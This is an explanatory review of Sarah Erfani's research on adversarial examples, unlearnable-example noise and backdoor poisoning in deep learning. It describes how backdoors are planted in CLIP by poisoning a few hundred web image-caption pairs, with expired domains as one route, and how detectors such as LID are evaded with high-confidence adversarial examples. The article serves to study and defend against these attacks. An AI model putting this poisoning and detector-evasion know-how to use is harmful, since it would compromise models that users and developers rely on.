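# Sarah Erfani's research on adversarial examples, backdoors and data poisoning in deep learning

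## Who Sarah Erfani is and which attacks her work studies

Sarah Erfani, who also publishes as Sarah Monazam Erfani, is a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne. She studies how tampering with inputs or training data can make deep learning systems fail, and which defences work. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and most current image recognition and language software relies on it. Her school's staff list, the University of Melbourne's *Academic staff*, gave her title as Professor in April 2026; her older page, the University of Melbourne's *Sarah Erfani*, gives it as Associate Professor. The earliest publications on the older page, from 2013, cover privacy in sensor networks and anomaly detection, which means finding records that do not fit the rest of a data set. Practitioners in telecommunications network management use her methods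 for learning from unlabelled data, according to ADM+S's *Sarah Erfani*, a profile by an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The first publication on her list about attacks on machine learning is a 2016 technical report on why higher-dimensional data make a model easier to fool.

Nearly all of this is joint work, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists her frequent co-authors in its entry *Sarah M. Erfani*. Hanxun Huang, Xingjun Ma and James Bailey worked with her on the papers about unlearnable data and many of those about backdoors. Hadi Dolatabadi and Christopher Leckie worked with her on attacks and on robust training that needs less computation, and Andrew Cullen and Benjamin Rubinstein on mathematical guarantees. Erfani was first author of several early anomaly detection papers, but a colleague is usually first author of the attack papers. In 2025 she received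 a Young Tall Poppy award, an Australian prize for early-career scientists. According to the award page, AIPS's *A/Prof Sarah Erfani* (2025), she aims to make AI "safe, trustworthy, and resilient" and uses mathematics, geometry and topology to find structural weaknesses in models before they cause harm. AIPS lists defence, healthcare and energy as areas of application but gives no test results. Searches turn up no statement by her on AI regulation or on catastrophic risk from AI.

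### What an attacker can touch

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For an image x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's answer is. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

A program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change. It then moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure checks what the network uses to lower its loss, so if a stray mark in the corner of a picture predicts the label, the network can learn to rely on it.

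*Adversarial examples* are inputs changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker can make them with access only to the inputs of a finished model. *Data poisoning* means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can use it to create a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small patch of pixels, and leaves it normal otherwise. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary accuracy test because the test images do not contain the trigger.

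*Unlearnable examples* are training examples with small added noise that stops a model from learning useful features from them. This is technically poisoning too, but the person adding the noise may own the photographs and want to keep them out of a face recognition system. Erfani (2021) defended this use in *Blocking AI to keep your personal data your own* as part of a "digital right" to control one's data.

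Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. A black-box attacker can still often use a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then applies them to the target. This works because an adversarial example that one network misclassifies is frequently misclassified by another.

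### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

To make an adversarial example, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and searches for a change δ to the image that drives the loss up, subject to a limit on its size:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The subscript ∞ means it applies to the largest change in any single pixel value. A common choice for images is 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

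Adversarial examples can be computed with the same software used for training, by changing the pixels instead of the parameters and raising the loss instead of lowering it. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, shifting every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and clips the image back to within ε of the original after each one. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it usually finds an image with a higher loss than the single-step method does.

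The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In *adversarial training*, the program runs PGD against the current network for each batch, replaces the images with the attacked versions, and updates the parameters on those. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because every update includes a multi-step attack.

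PGD may not get near the true inner maximum, because the loss has many local peaks, and a search that stops at a low one would train the network against a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence about one family of attacks, but any attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and PGD could miss a rare higher peak. A robustness certificate, which guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction, needs an upper bound.

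Their best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the period classified about 95% of clean images correctly and almost none under a strong attack, so 46% was a large gain, although the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. These results date from 2017 and are a poor guide to what robust training can achieve today.

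### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Unlike adversarial training, a detector tries to flag suspicious inputs without changing the model. This is close to anomaly detection, where Erfani started. She and her co-authors applied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to the problem, an estimate of how many directions the data spread in around a given point.

The idea comes from how volume grows. Double the radius of a disc and its area goes up four times; double the radius of a ball and its volume goes up eight times. The dimension is the exponent, and one can read it off: ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. For data, replace volume with F(r), the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point of interest. The LID there is the limit of

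$$\frac{r \, F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) grows like a constant times r^m, the expression equals m, as it should.

Nobody knows F for real images, so LID has to come from a sample. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a paper with Erfani among its nine authors, used an existing estimator based on the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

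$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

Here r_i is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, and r_k the distance to the furthest of the k.

With k = 3 and distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the logarithms of the ratios are −0.693, −0.223 and 0, their mean is −0.305, and the estimate is about 3.3. With distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.105, −0.051 and 0, their mean is −0.052, and the estimate is about 19. Three neighbours are far too few for a real measurement, but the example correctly shows that the estimate is higher when the distances are more alike. In a space of few dimensions, some neighbours lie much closer than others. In 19 dimensions, only about one in half a million points inside a ball lies within half its radius, so the neighbours lie close together near the edge.

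The LID estimate depends only on the ratios of the distances, so it does not change if every distance doubles. This distinguishes LID from measures of density. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a normal point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same kernel density (a smoothed count of nearby points), but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36.

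The paper gives a rough argument, not a proof, for why an adversarial image would have a high LID. Natural images lie on a thin, curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attack may change every pixel, so it will probably push the image slightly off the sheet. The displaced image's nearest neighbours then tend to come from several sheets, and together they span more directions than any one sheet does.

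### The 2018 detector and its defeat

To turn this into a detector, Ma and colleagues took normal images in random batches of 100 and made two altered copies of each image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same magnitude. The noisy copies were meant to stop the detector from treating any disturbance as an attack. At each layer of the network, they measured the distances between each image's activations and those of the normal batch, then computed LID from the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours. This gave each image a list of LID values, one per layer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate the adversarial images' lists from those of the normal and noisy images.

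They reported results as AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Against Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's optimisation-based attack, then perhaps the strongest known, the LID detector scored 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The best competing detector, which combined kernel density with a measure of the network's uncertainty, scored 95.35%, 93.77% and 90.66%. LID did less well against the fast gradient method on CIFAR-10, scoring 82.38%. A detector trained only on that simple attack still scored 93.32% against Carlini and Wagner's.

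All of these attacks ignored the detector, and a real attacker might not. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Ma and colleagues tried one themselves, by adding the LID score to the quantity the attack minimises, so that it would look for images that were close to the original, wrongly classified and low in LID all at once:

$$\min \; \|x - x_{adv}\|_2^2 + \alpha\big(\ell(x_{adv}) + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x_{adv}))\big)$$

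The constant α sets how much weight the attacker gives to fooling the system relative to staying close to the original. On 1,000 images per dataset, the attack failed every time against the full detector and between 95.7% and 100% of the time against a version that used a single layer. According to the paper, adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection harder.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the same 100% failure rate as a sign that the attack's search was stuck. The attack had no limit on how far it could change an image, so it should always have succeeded, if only by turning the picture into a different one. They attributed the failure to changes in the image's nearest neighbours. The gradient points towards a lower LID relative to the current neighbours, but these change as the image moves, so the old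 direction is no longer a good one.

This is an example of what they called obfuscated gradients, where adversarial examples still exist but the defence disrupts the gradients that attackers use to find them. They found the problem in seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which was one of the two defences without the problem.

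What beat the LID detector was not an adaptive attack at all. Athalye and colleagues ignored the LID term and made *high-confidence* adversarial examples on the bare classifier. An ordinary attack of Carlini and Wagner's type stops as soon as the label flips; a high-confidence one carries on until the network strongly prefers the wrong answer. With a budget of only 0.015 per pixel, these images cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as benign, against 98% for untouched images. (The summary table in the same paper has 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, a small mismatch that changes nothing.)

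Ma and colleagues presented the detector as a proof of concept, used default attack settings, and left variations in attack confidence to future work. They also told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend LID as a defence. But the paper did argue that the detector was robust to an adaptive attack, and it was fair to challenge that claim.

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether training on harder examples could fix the detector. They trained and tested it on the same attack at the same confidence setting. On CIFAR-10 it caught 89% of Carlini and Wagner's examples at the lowest setting, but only 43% at a middle setting and 40% at the highest. Even at the lowest setting, it caught only 43% of the examples from EAD, a related attack that also penalises the summed size of the pixel changes. Training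 on all the confidence levels together worked worse, with detection below 45% for every attack on both datasets. In many of these cases the AUC was still above 80%, even though the detector missed more than half of the attacks.

The detector was also weak against transfer attacks, though some of the low detection rates need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 1% of the lowest-confidence Carlini and Wagner examples made on another network, but the target network classified 96% of those examples correctly anyway, so there was little to detect. The MNIST result is more damaging because high-confidence EAD examples from another network fooled the target almost every time, and the detector caught about 31% of them.

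Athalye and colleagues asked whether a large LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Lu and colleagues' results suggest it is a by-product, at least for this estimator on these two datasets. The answer matters beyond this detector because Erfani and her co-authors later used distances between neighbours to look for poisoned training data. It also affects how to test a defence. An adaptive attack may fail only because it is a poor attack, so testers need to find out why it failed, and also try ordinary attacks at other settings, before counting the failure as evidence that the defence works.

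## Unlearnable examples: noise meant to keep data out of AI training

Adversarial training uses noise that raises a network's loss, whereas Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, used noise that lowers it. Erfani was the third of five authors. The team wanted people to be able to post photographs that look normal to friends but are useless for training a model. They assumed that the owner adds the noise once, before uploading, and cannot control how anyone trains on the images afterwards.

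### Error-minimising noise

The method solves this problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum changed to a minimum, so the network's parameters θ and the noise δ are both chosen to reduce the same loss.

A loss near zero matters because the size of a training update depends on how wrong the network is. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p. At p = 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and the gradient's size is 0.9. If noise raises p to 0.999, both fall to about 0.001. The gradient is then 900 times smaller, so the image hardly changes the network even though it is still in the training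 set.

Huang and colleagues found the noise by alternating between the two minimisations:

1. Train a network for a few batches on the images with their current noise (10 batches for CIFAR-10).
2. Go through the images and update the noise with projected gradient descent, run downhill. Each image gets 20 steps of size ε/10.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

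They kept the first step short, presumably because the noise could do little to lower the error of a network that had already learned the pictures. The limit ε was 8 out of 255 for small images and 16 out of 255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The noise can be *per-image*, different for every picture, or *per-class*, a single pattern added to every picture with the same label, such as all the photographs of one person. Making per-class noise for CIFAR-10 took about 10% as long as an ordinary training run, and making per-image noise took about 60% as long.

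Per-class noise predicts the label perfectly, so the network learns the noise and ignores the picture. A backdoor trigger works in much the same way but leaves accuracy on clean images intact. Huang and colleagues thought per-image noise worked differently. They saw no explicit link between the noise and the label, and argued that the network ignores examples whose loss is already low.

Later evidence suggests that both forms are shortcuts. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, subtracted the clean pictures from the protected ones and trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. It got 100% of the labels right for the 2021 per-image noise, compared with 54% for one trained on the clean pictures. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports a similar result for four other protections. Networks trained on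 the protected data correctly classified 86% to 100% of new test images that carried the noise for their own class, but only 0% to 6% of those that carried the noise for another class. So the networks learned something from the protected data, but it didn't help them classify clean pictures.

### The 2021 results

To test the noise, Huang and colleagues trained networks on protected images and measured their accuracy on clean ones. Low accuracy means that the protection worked. These are the results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow and training on protected images on the right:

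| Dataset | Classes | Per-image noise | Per-class noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

Random guessing would score 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred, so the per-class results are close to chance. The two ImageNet baselines differ because the per-image runs used only a fifth of the data. Noise made with ResNet-18 also worked against three other networks. It was weakest against VGG-11, an older design, which reached 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36% on SVHN when trained on images with per-image noise.

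All of these runs protected the whole training set. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10 with per-image noise and left the rest clean, accuracy rose to 86.85%, compared with 84.30% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone. With 40% protected, accuracy was 93.10%, compared with 92.56% for the clean 60% alone. The protected images therefore added little to training, as their owners would want, but a company training the model would also lose little accuracy because it would have enough clean images from other people.

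The face recognition study used WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people. Huang and colleagues protected the training photographs of only 50 of them. The trained network recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

Face verification was harder to stop. A verification system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and checks whether two lists are similar enough to belong to the same person. With only 50 people protected, the network still learned good features from the other 10,525, so it could compare photographs of the protected people fairly well. Verification failed only when Huang and colleagues protected the entire training set. The AUC then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

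### Erfani's public case

In her June 2021 article on the "digital right" to control one's data, Erfani described neural networks as "lazy learners" that ignore an example once it no longer improves their performance. She suggested that people could add the noise before sharing pictures, and that companies could release proprietary data without worrying that others would train on it. A similar method might work for audio, with sound pressure in place of pixel values. She wrote that real use still required a lot of work, such as building an app for everyone, but that "it is feasible".

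In one of her examples, a face recognition model trained on someone's protected photographs would fail to recognise that person on CCTV. The 50-person experiment supports this only for systems that learn each person as a separate class. Systems that compare a camera image with a stored photograph can learn their features from other people's faces, so the experiment does not show that they would fail too. The experiments better support her case for companies, because one owner can protect a whole dataset.

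### Ways to remove the noise

Huang and colleagues had already found that adversarial training could get around their noise. On protected CIFAR-10, it reached about 85% accuracy on clean test images. They pointed out that this was still some ten points below ordinary training on clean data, and that tripling the noise to 24 out of 255 lowered accuracy to 79%. But adversarial training itself causes most of the ten-point drop. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' runs, it reached 87.16% on clean CIFAR-10 and 85.64% on the version with per-image noise, so the noise accounted for only about 1.5 points.

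Per-class noise turned out to be easy to subtract. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the protected pixels. It learned one weight pattern per class, and for per-class noise these patterns closely resembled the noise. They converted the patterns into a set of perpendicular directions Q, and removed from every image X whatever lay along them:

$$X_r = (I - QQ^{\top})X$$

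For CIFAR-10, this removes only 10 of 3,072 dimensions, so most of the image remains. A network trained on the cleaned images reached 89.98% accuracy, up from 14.49%. The method was much weaker against the 2021 per-image noise, where accuracy reached 65.17%. These results support Huang and colleagues' earlier warning that per-class noise might be easier to expose.

Erfani also co-wrote one of the strongest attacks on the idea. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step. Their method, AVATAR, first adds Gaussian noise to a protected image $\tilde{x}$:

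$$\bar{x}_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,\tilde{x} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise, not the perturbation budget, and α falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t* grows. The random noise masks the protective noise but leaves the main shapes visible. The diffusion model then runs backwards from step t* and produces a clean-looking picture without the protective pattern, because it has learned what natural images look like. The number of steps must be large enough to remove the protection but small enough to preserve the content of the picture.

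Dolatabadi and colleagues tested AVATAR against seven protections on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the protected images reached between 8% and 25% accuracy. AVATAR raised this to between 86% and 92%, compared with 94.50% for training on clean data. For the 2021 noise, accuracy rose from 24.85% to 90.95%. The most effective protection before AVATAR was applied was a targeted form of adversarial noise, which held accuracy to 7.86%, although Huang and colleagues had concluded that adversarial noise was useless when made separately for each image.

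AVATAR performed worse on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy against the 2021 noise from 1.78% to 72.84%, compared with 80.05% for clean data. But accuracy reached only 39.79% against "robust" noise designed to withstand adversarial training, and 59.85% against a protection made of coloured patches. In a face recognition test modelled on the 2021 test, AVATAR restored recognition for every protection except the patches, which were plainly visible in the photographs.

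The attacker needs a diffusion model trained on similar images, though not necessarily the same ones. This is easy to meet because pretrained diffusion models are free to download. For the 2021 noise on CIFAR-10, a model trained on small ImageNet pictures gave 90.17% accuracy, almost as good as one trained on CIFAR-10 itself. One trained on ten roughly matching ImageNet classes gave 83.78%, and even one trained on CIFAR-10 images that carried another protection gave 64.03%.

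Dolatabadi and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the cleaned image stays within a bounded distance of the original, and that larger protective noise takes more diffusion steps to remove. They concluded that an image cannot be both well protected and visually unharmed, but the theorem does not prove this. It bounds the error of one cleaning method, and does not show that every small perturbation must fail against that method.

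In the paper's comparison with simpler methods, converting images protected with the 2021 noise to greyscale restored accuracy to 92.09%, slightly more than AVATAR's diffusion model did. But greyscale failed against several other protections, including the targeted adversarial noise, where accuracy was 9.57%, while AVATAR works against nearly all of them.

### A provable bound and its conditions

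Low accuracy in a test shows only that the methods tried so far have failed. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the accuracy that a network trained on protected data could reach. They trained a stand-in network on the protected images and made 1,000 copies of the network, adding random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each copy's weights. They then measured each copy's accuracy on clean test images.

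Suppose that another network's weights come from the same kind of random distribution, but with its centre moved by a distance of at most η. The theorem says that with probability at least q, this network's accuracy is no higher than the accuracy at quantile q̄ of the original copies, where

$$\bar{q} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \eta/\sigma\big)$$

and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Take q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, adding 1.25 gives 2.53, and Φ(2.53) is 0.994. The bound is therefore roughly the accuracy that 994 of the 1,000 copies do not exceed, with a small allowance for sampling error. For their own noise on CIFAR-10, it came to between 10.1% and 13.7%, depending on η, which is barely above guessing.

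The guarantee covers only weights drawn at random from a region around the stand-in network, but someone who trains a network chooses its weights deliberately. All the image experiments used per-class noise, because training with per-image noise did not converge well. The bound also differs little between strong and weak protections. With the same settings and η = 1, it was 13.43% for the new noise and 14.33% for noise made by the 2021 method. Projection and adversarial training both defeat the 2021 per-class noise, so a low bound does not show that a protection is hard to remove.

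Wang, Xue and colleagues also tested networks outside the certified region. They trained one normally on the protected images and then fine-tuned it on 20% of the clean training set, which raised its accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37%. The 13.7% limit therefore does not hold for a network retrained with clean data. The result is not evidence that the network learned much from the protected images, because training from scratch on a clean 20% gave 84.30% in the 2021 experiments.

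In its public announcement, CSIRO (2025), the agency behind the work, described a broader mathematical guarantee than the theorem provides, saying that it holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts". It also said that the method was still theoretical, with results only for images and from a controlled laboratory setting.

### Newer noise in 2026

Other researchers have tried to make noise that survives known removal methods. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of change in a method called DUNE. One is pixel noise of up to 8 out of 255, which makes each image resemble a different class to a network. The other shifts the brightness of the red, green and blue channels by amounts fixed for each class. Removal methods that strip out fine detail leave the colour shift in place, and methods that target colour leave the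 pixel noise.

They tested DUNE and 12 earlier protections on CIFAR-10 against seven removal methods. For the 2021 noise, the best method restored accuracy to 89.09%. For DUNE, adversarial training restored it to 24.96%, and the best method, a form of diffusion cleaning, restored it to 57.49%. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy to 67.97% by combining two simple steps, normalising each image's colour channels and compressing it as a JPEG.

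The adversarial training figure may also be too low. In the same tests, adversarial training reached only 69.72% on the 2021 noise, while Huang and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had both reached about 85%. The version used against DUNE was therefore probably weaker than theirs. Similarly, the robust noise of 2022 appeared to resist adversarial training until Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed the training settings and reached 87.07%.

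Face recognition systems usually crop the face out of a photograph and resize it before training, which can make noise designed for the whole picture ineffective. Newer methods add noise only to the face and simulate the cropping and resizing while searching for that noise, so that it still works on the extracted face.

The idea has also spread beyond image classifiers. *TextCloak* (2026) applies it to text that companies might use to fine-tune language models, and tests it on instruction following and reasoning. For image generators, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), protection succeeds when the model produces worse pictures or fails to learn a particular person or style.

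### Protection that cannot be updated

The most serious objection, which applies whatever the removal method, is that a photograph can't be updated like software once someone has copied it. Huang and colleagues assumed this in their work, and both Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Dolatabadi and colleagues raised it as a reason to doubt the whole approach. The owner has to choose noise that will withstand every future removal method, while the person who holds the copy can wait for a better one.

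Newer methods have already weakened the protection that the 2021 noise gave. In the original paper, models trained on CIFAR-10 images with per-image noise reached 58.51% accuracy with the best of four data augmentation methods, and about 85% with adversarial training. Two years later, greyscale conversion and diffusion models each raised accuracy above 90% on noise made by the same method. Anyone who had saved the protected images in 2021 could have used either one, even if the website had since replaced its pictures with better-protected versions.

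Protection could still be worthwhile if it made scraping more expensive or lasted until the data had lost its value. The 2021 noise, at least, adds little expense. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests, greyscale conversion lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 only from 94.50% to 92.89%, so a company could convert every picture it collected without checking which ones were protected. A delay might be enough for a commercial dataset that goes out of date within a year, but it would help much less with photographs of a face, which can identify the same person for many years.

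A guarantee that covered every way of cleaning the images and training on them would answer the objection. But Wang, Xue and colleagues' bound applies to a network trained on cleaned images only if its weights happen to fall in the certified region.

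## Backdoors: finding poisoned data and triggered behaviour

Unlearnable noise lowers a model's accuracy, which alerts the person training it that something is wrong, but a backdoored model behaves normally until someone shows it the trigger. Erfani has co-written methods for deleting poisoned examples before training, keeping the network from learning them during training, and catching triggered inputs once the model is in use.

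### How a few hundred pairs can backdoor CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. Developers train them on pictures and captions from the web. Each training step moves a picture's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions in the batch. The trained model can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picking the closest.

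To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a small patch to some training pictures and gives them captions about a chosen target, such as bananas. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis showed in 2022 that poisoning 0.01% of the picture-caption pairs is enough, which is about 300 pairs in a dataset of three million. Attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10%. Large web datasets are usually lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and other colleagues estimated that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset would cost about $10.

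In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to find poisoned image-text pairs in CC3M, a public dataset of about three million pairs. Many links had expired, so they could download only 2.3 million pairs, and a poisoning rate of 0.01% meant about 230 poisoned pairs.

### Sparse neighbourhoods

Every poisoned picture contains the same trigger, so CLIP places them all in one region, far from the clean pictures. They are so rare that a random batch seldom holds more than one. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that the other 1,023 pairs in a batch of 1,024 are all clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. A poisoned picture's sixteenth-nearest neighbour in the batch is therefore almost certainly a distant clean picture, while a clean picture has similar ones nearby.

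The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, or k-dist, is already a usable score. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) divides it by the same distance for each of the neighbours and takes the average:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Suppose that a picture is 60 units from its sixteenth-nearest neighbour, and that each of its neighbours is 30 units from its own sixteenth-nearest neighbour. The picture's score is 60 divided by 30, or 2. A picture in evenly populated surroundings scores about 1. Dividing by the neighbours' distances helps keep scores low for clean pictures of rare subjects, which may be isolated but have neighbours that are isolated too. A further variant, DAO, raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

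Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on the poisoned data, computed the embeddings, and scored each picture against a random batch of 2,048 pairs. These are some of their detection scores with ResNet-50 as the image network, given as AUC, where 50% is guessing:

| Attack | Share poisoned | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Cognitive Distillation | LID | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 27.86% | 97.17% | 99.29% | 99.86% |
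| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 63.50% | 48.68% | 88.23% | 97.10% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 61.69% | 98.33% | 61.07% | 99.61% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 56.07% | 99.19% | 57.07% | 99.85% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 60.07% | 99.64% | 54.94% | 99.88% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 53.24% | 95.33% | 97.11% | 98.74% |

The older detectors were designed for classifiers, and many need class labels, which CLIP's training data lacks. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the examples with the lowest training loss, because a classifier learns a trigger quickly. In CLIP, the loss for a pair also depends on the other pairs in the batch, so it is a noisy signal. Cognitive Distillation, an earlier method that Erfani co-developed, searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. It works well on most of these attacks but does no better than guessing when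 the attacker leaves the captions unchanged and adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas. It also took 11.2 hours on CC3M, compared with about 15 minutes for SLOF.

As the share of patched pictures rose from 0.01% to 1%, LID's AUC fell from 99.29% to 0.29%. An AUC near zero means that the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, with the poisoned pictures now lowest in LID. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore can't know which end of the ranking to delete.

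The other scores worked better, and somewhat better than one would expect from the explanation. At a 5% poisoning rate, a batch of 2,048 holds about 100 poisoned pictures, enough to fill a neighbourhood of 16. Yet k-dist still scored 100%, presumably because poisoned pictures are farther from each other than clean ones are. At 10%, SLOF dropped to 63.00%, but using 256 neighbours instead of 16 brought it back to 99.99%.

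### What it costs to clean a dataset

The 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors cover only the scoring. The defender first has to train a CLIP model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours, and then train another on the data left after filtering. The method protects this final model, but the defender can't use it to filter a dataset before doing any training.

A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms when poisoned pictures are rare. When SLOF caught 95% of the patched pictures, it wrongly flagged 0.25% of the clean ones. In a set of 2.3 million, that is about 5,750 clean pictures flagged along with some 220 poisoned ones. For the attack with unchanged captions, the false alarm rate was 11.23%, or more than 250,000 pictures.

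False alarms do little harm in this use. Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Both accuracy figures are low because CC3M is small for training CLIP. The attack that used a photo filter as its trigger still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and the attack with several triggers and targets succeeded 15.0% of the time. Many of the flagged clean pairs were of little use for training, such as placeholder pictures reading "this image is no longer available" with the original caption still attached.

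Results were worse when the image network was a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet-50. SLOF's AUC for the faint overlaid picture fell to 88.43%, although k-dist still reached 99.68%. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any chosen network on it.

They also tried an adaptive attack that added the SLOF score of the poisoned pictures to the loss. This gave the attacker control of training, which a data poisoner would not have. The backdoor still worked every time, but detection rose from 99.86% to 100%. They argue that the attacker would have to account for every possible neighbourhood, which is infeasible with millions of pictures.

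That result is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that minimises a detection score should not make detection easier, so the attack's search probably went wrong, as it did in the adaptive attack on the 2018 LID detector. In a fairer test, the attacker would choose only the pictures and captions, and would look for triggers that place the poisoned pictures in crowded regions.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

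Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on the original CC3M dataset and inspected the highest-scoring pictures by hand. They found a group of similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These pictures occur 798 times, which is about 0.03% of the dataset and three times the poisoning rate that was enough for the patch attack.

To test whether these pictures acted as a backdoor, they searched for a pattern that would move any picture's embedding towards that caption. They pasted the pattern they found onto ImageNet pictures, and it succeeded 92.38% of the time on their own model. A second pattern succeeded 98.92% of the time on a model released by OpenCLIP, a widely used open-source version of CLIP. That model was trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind.

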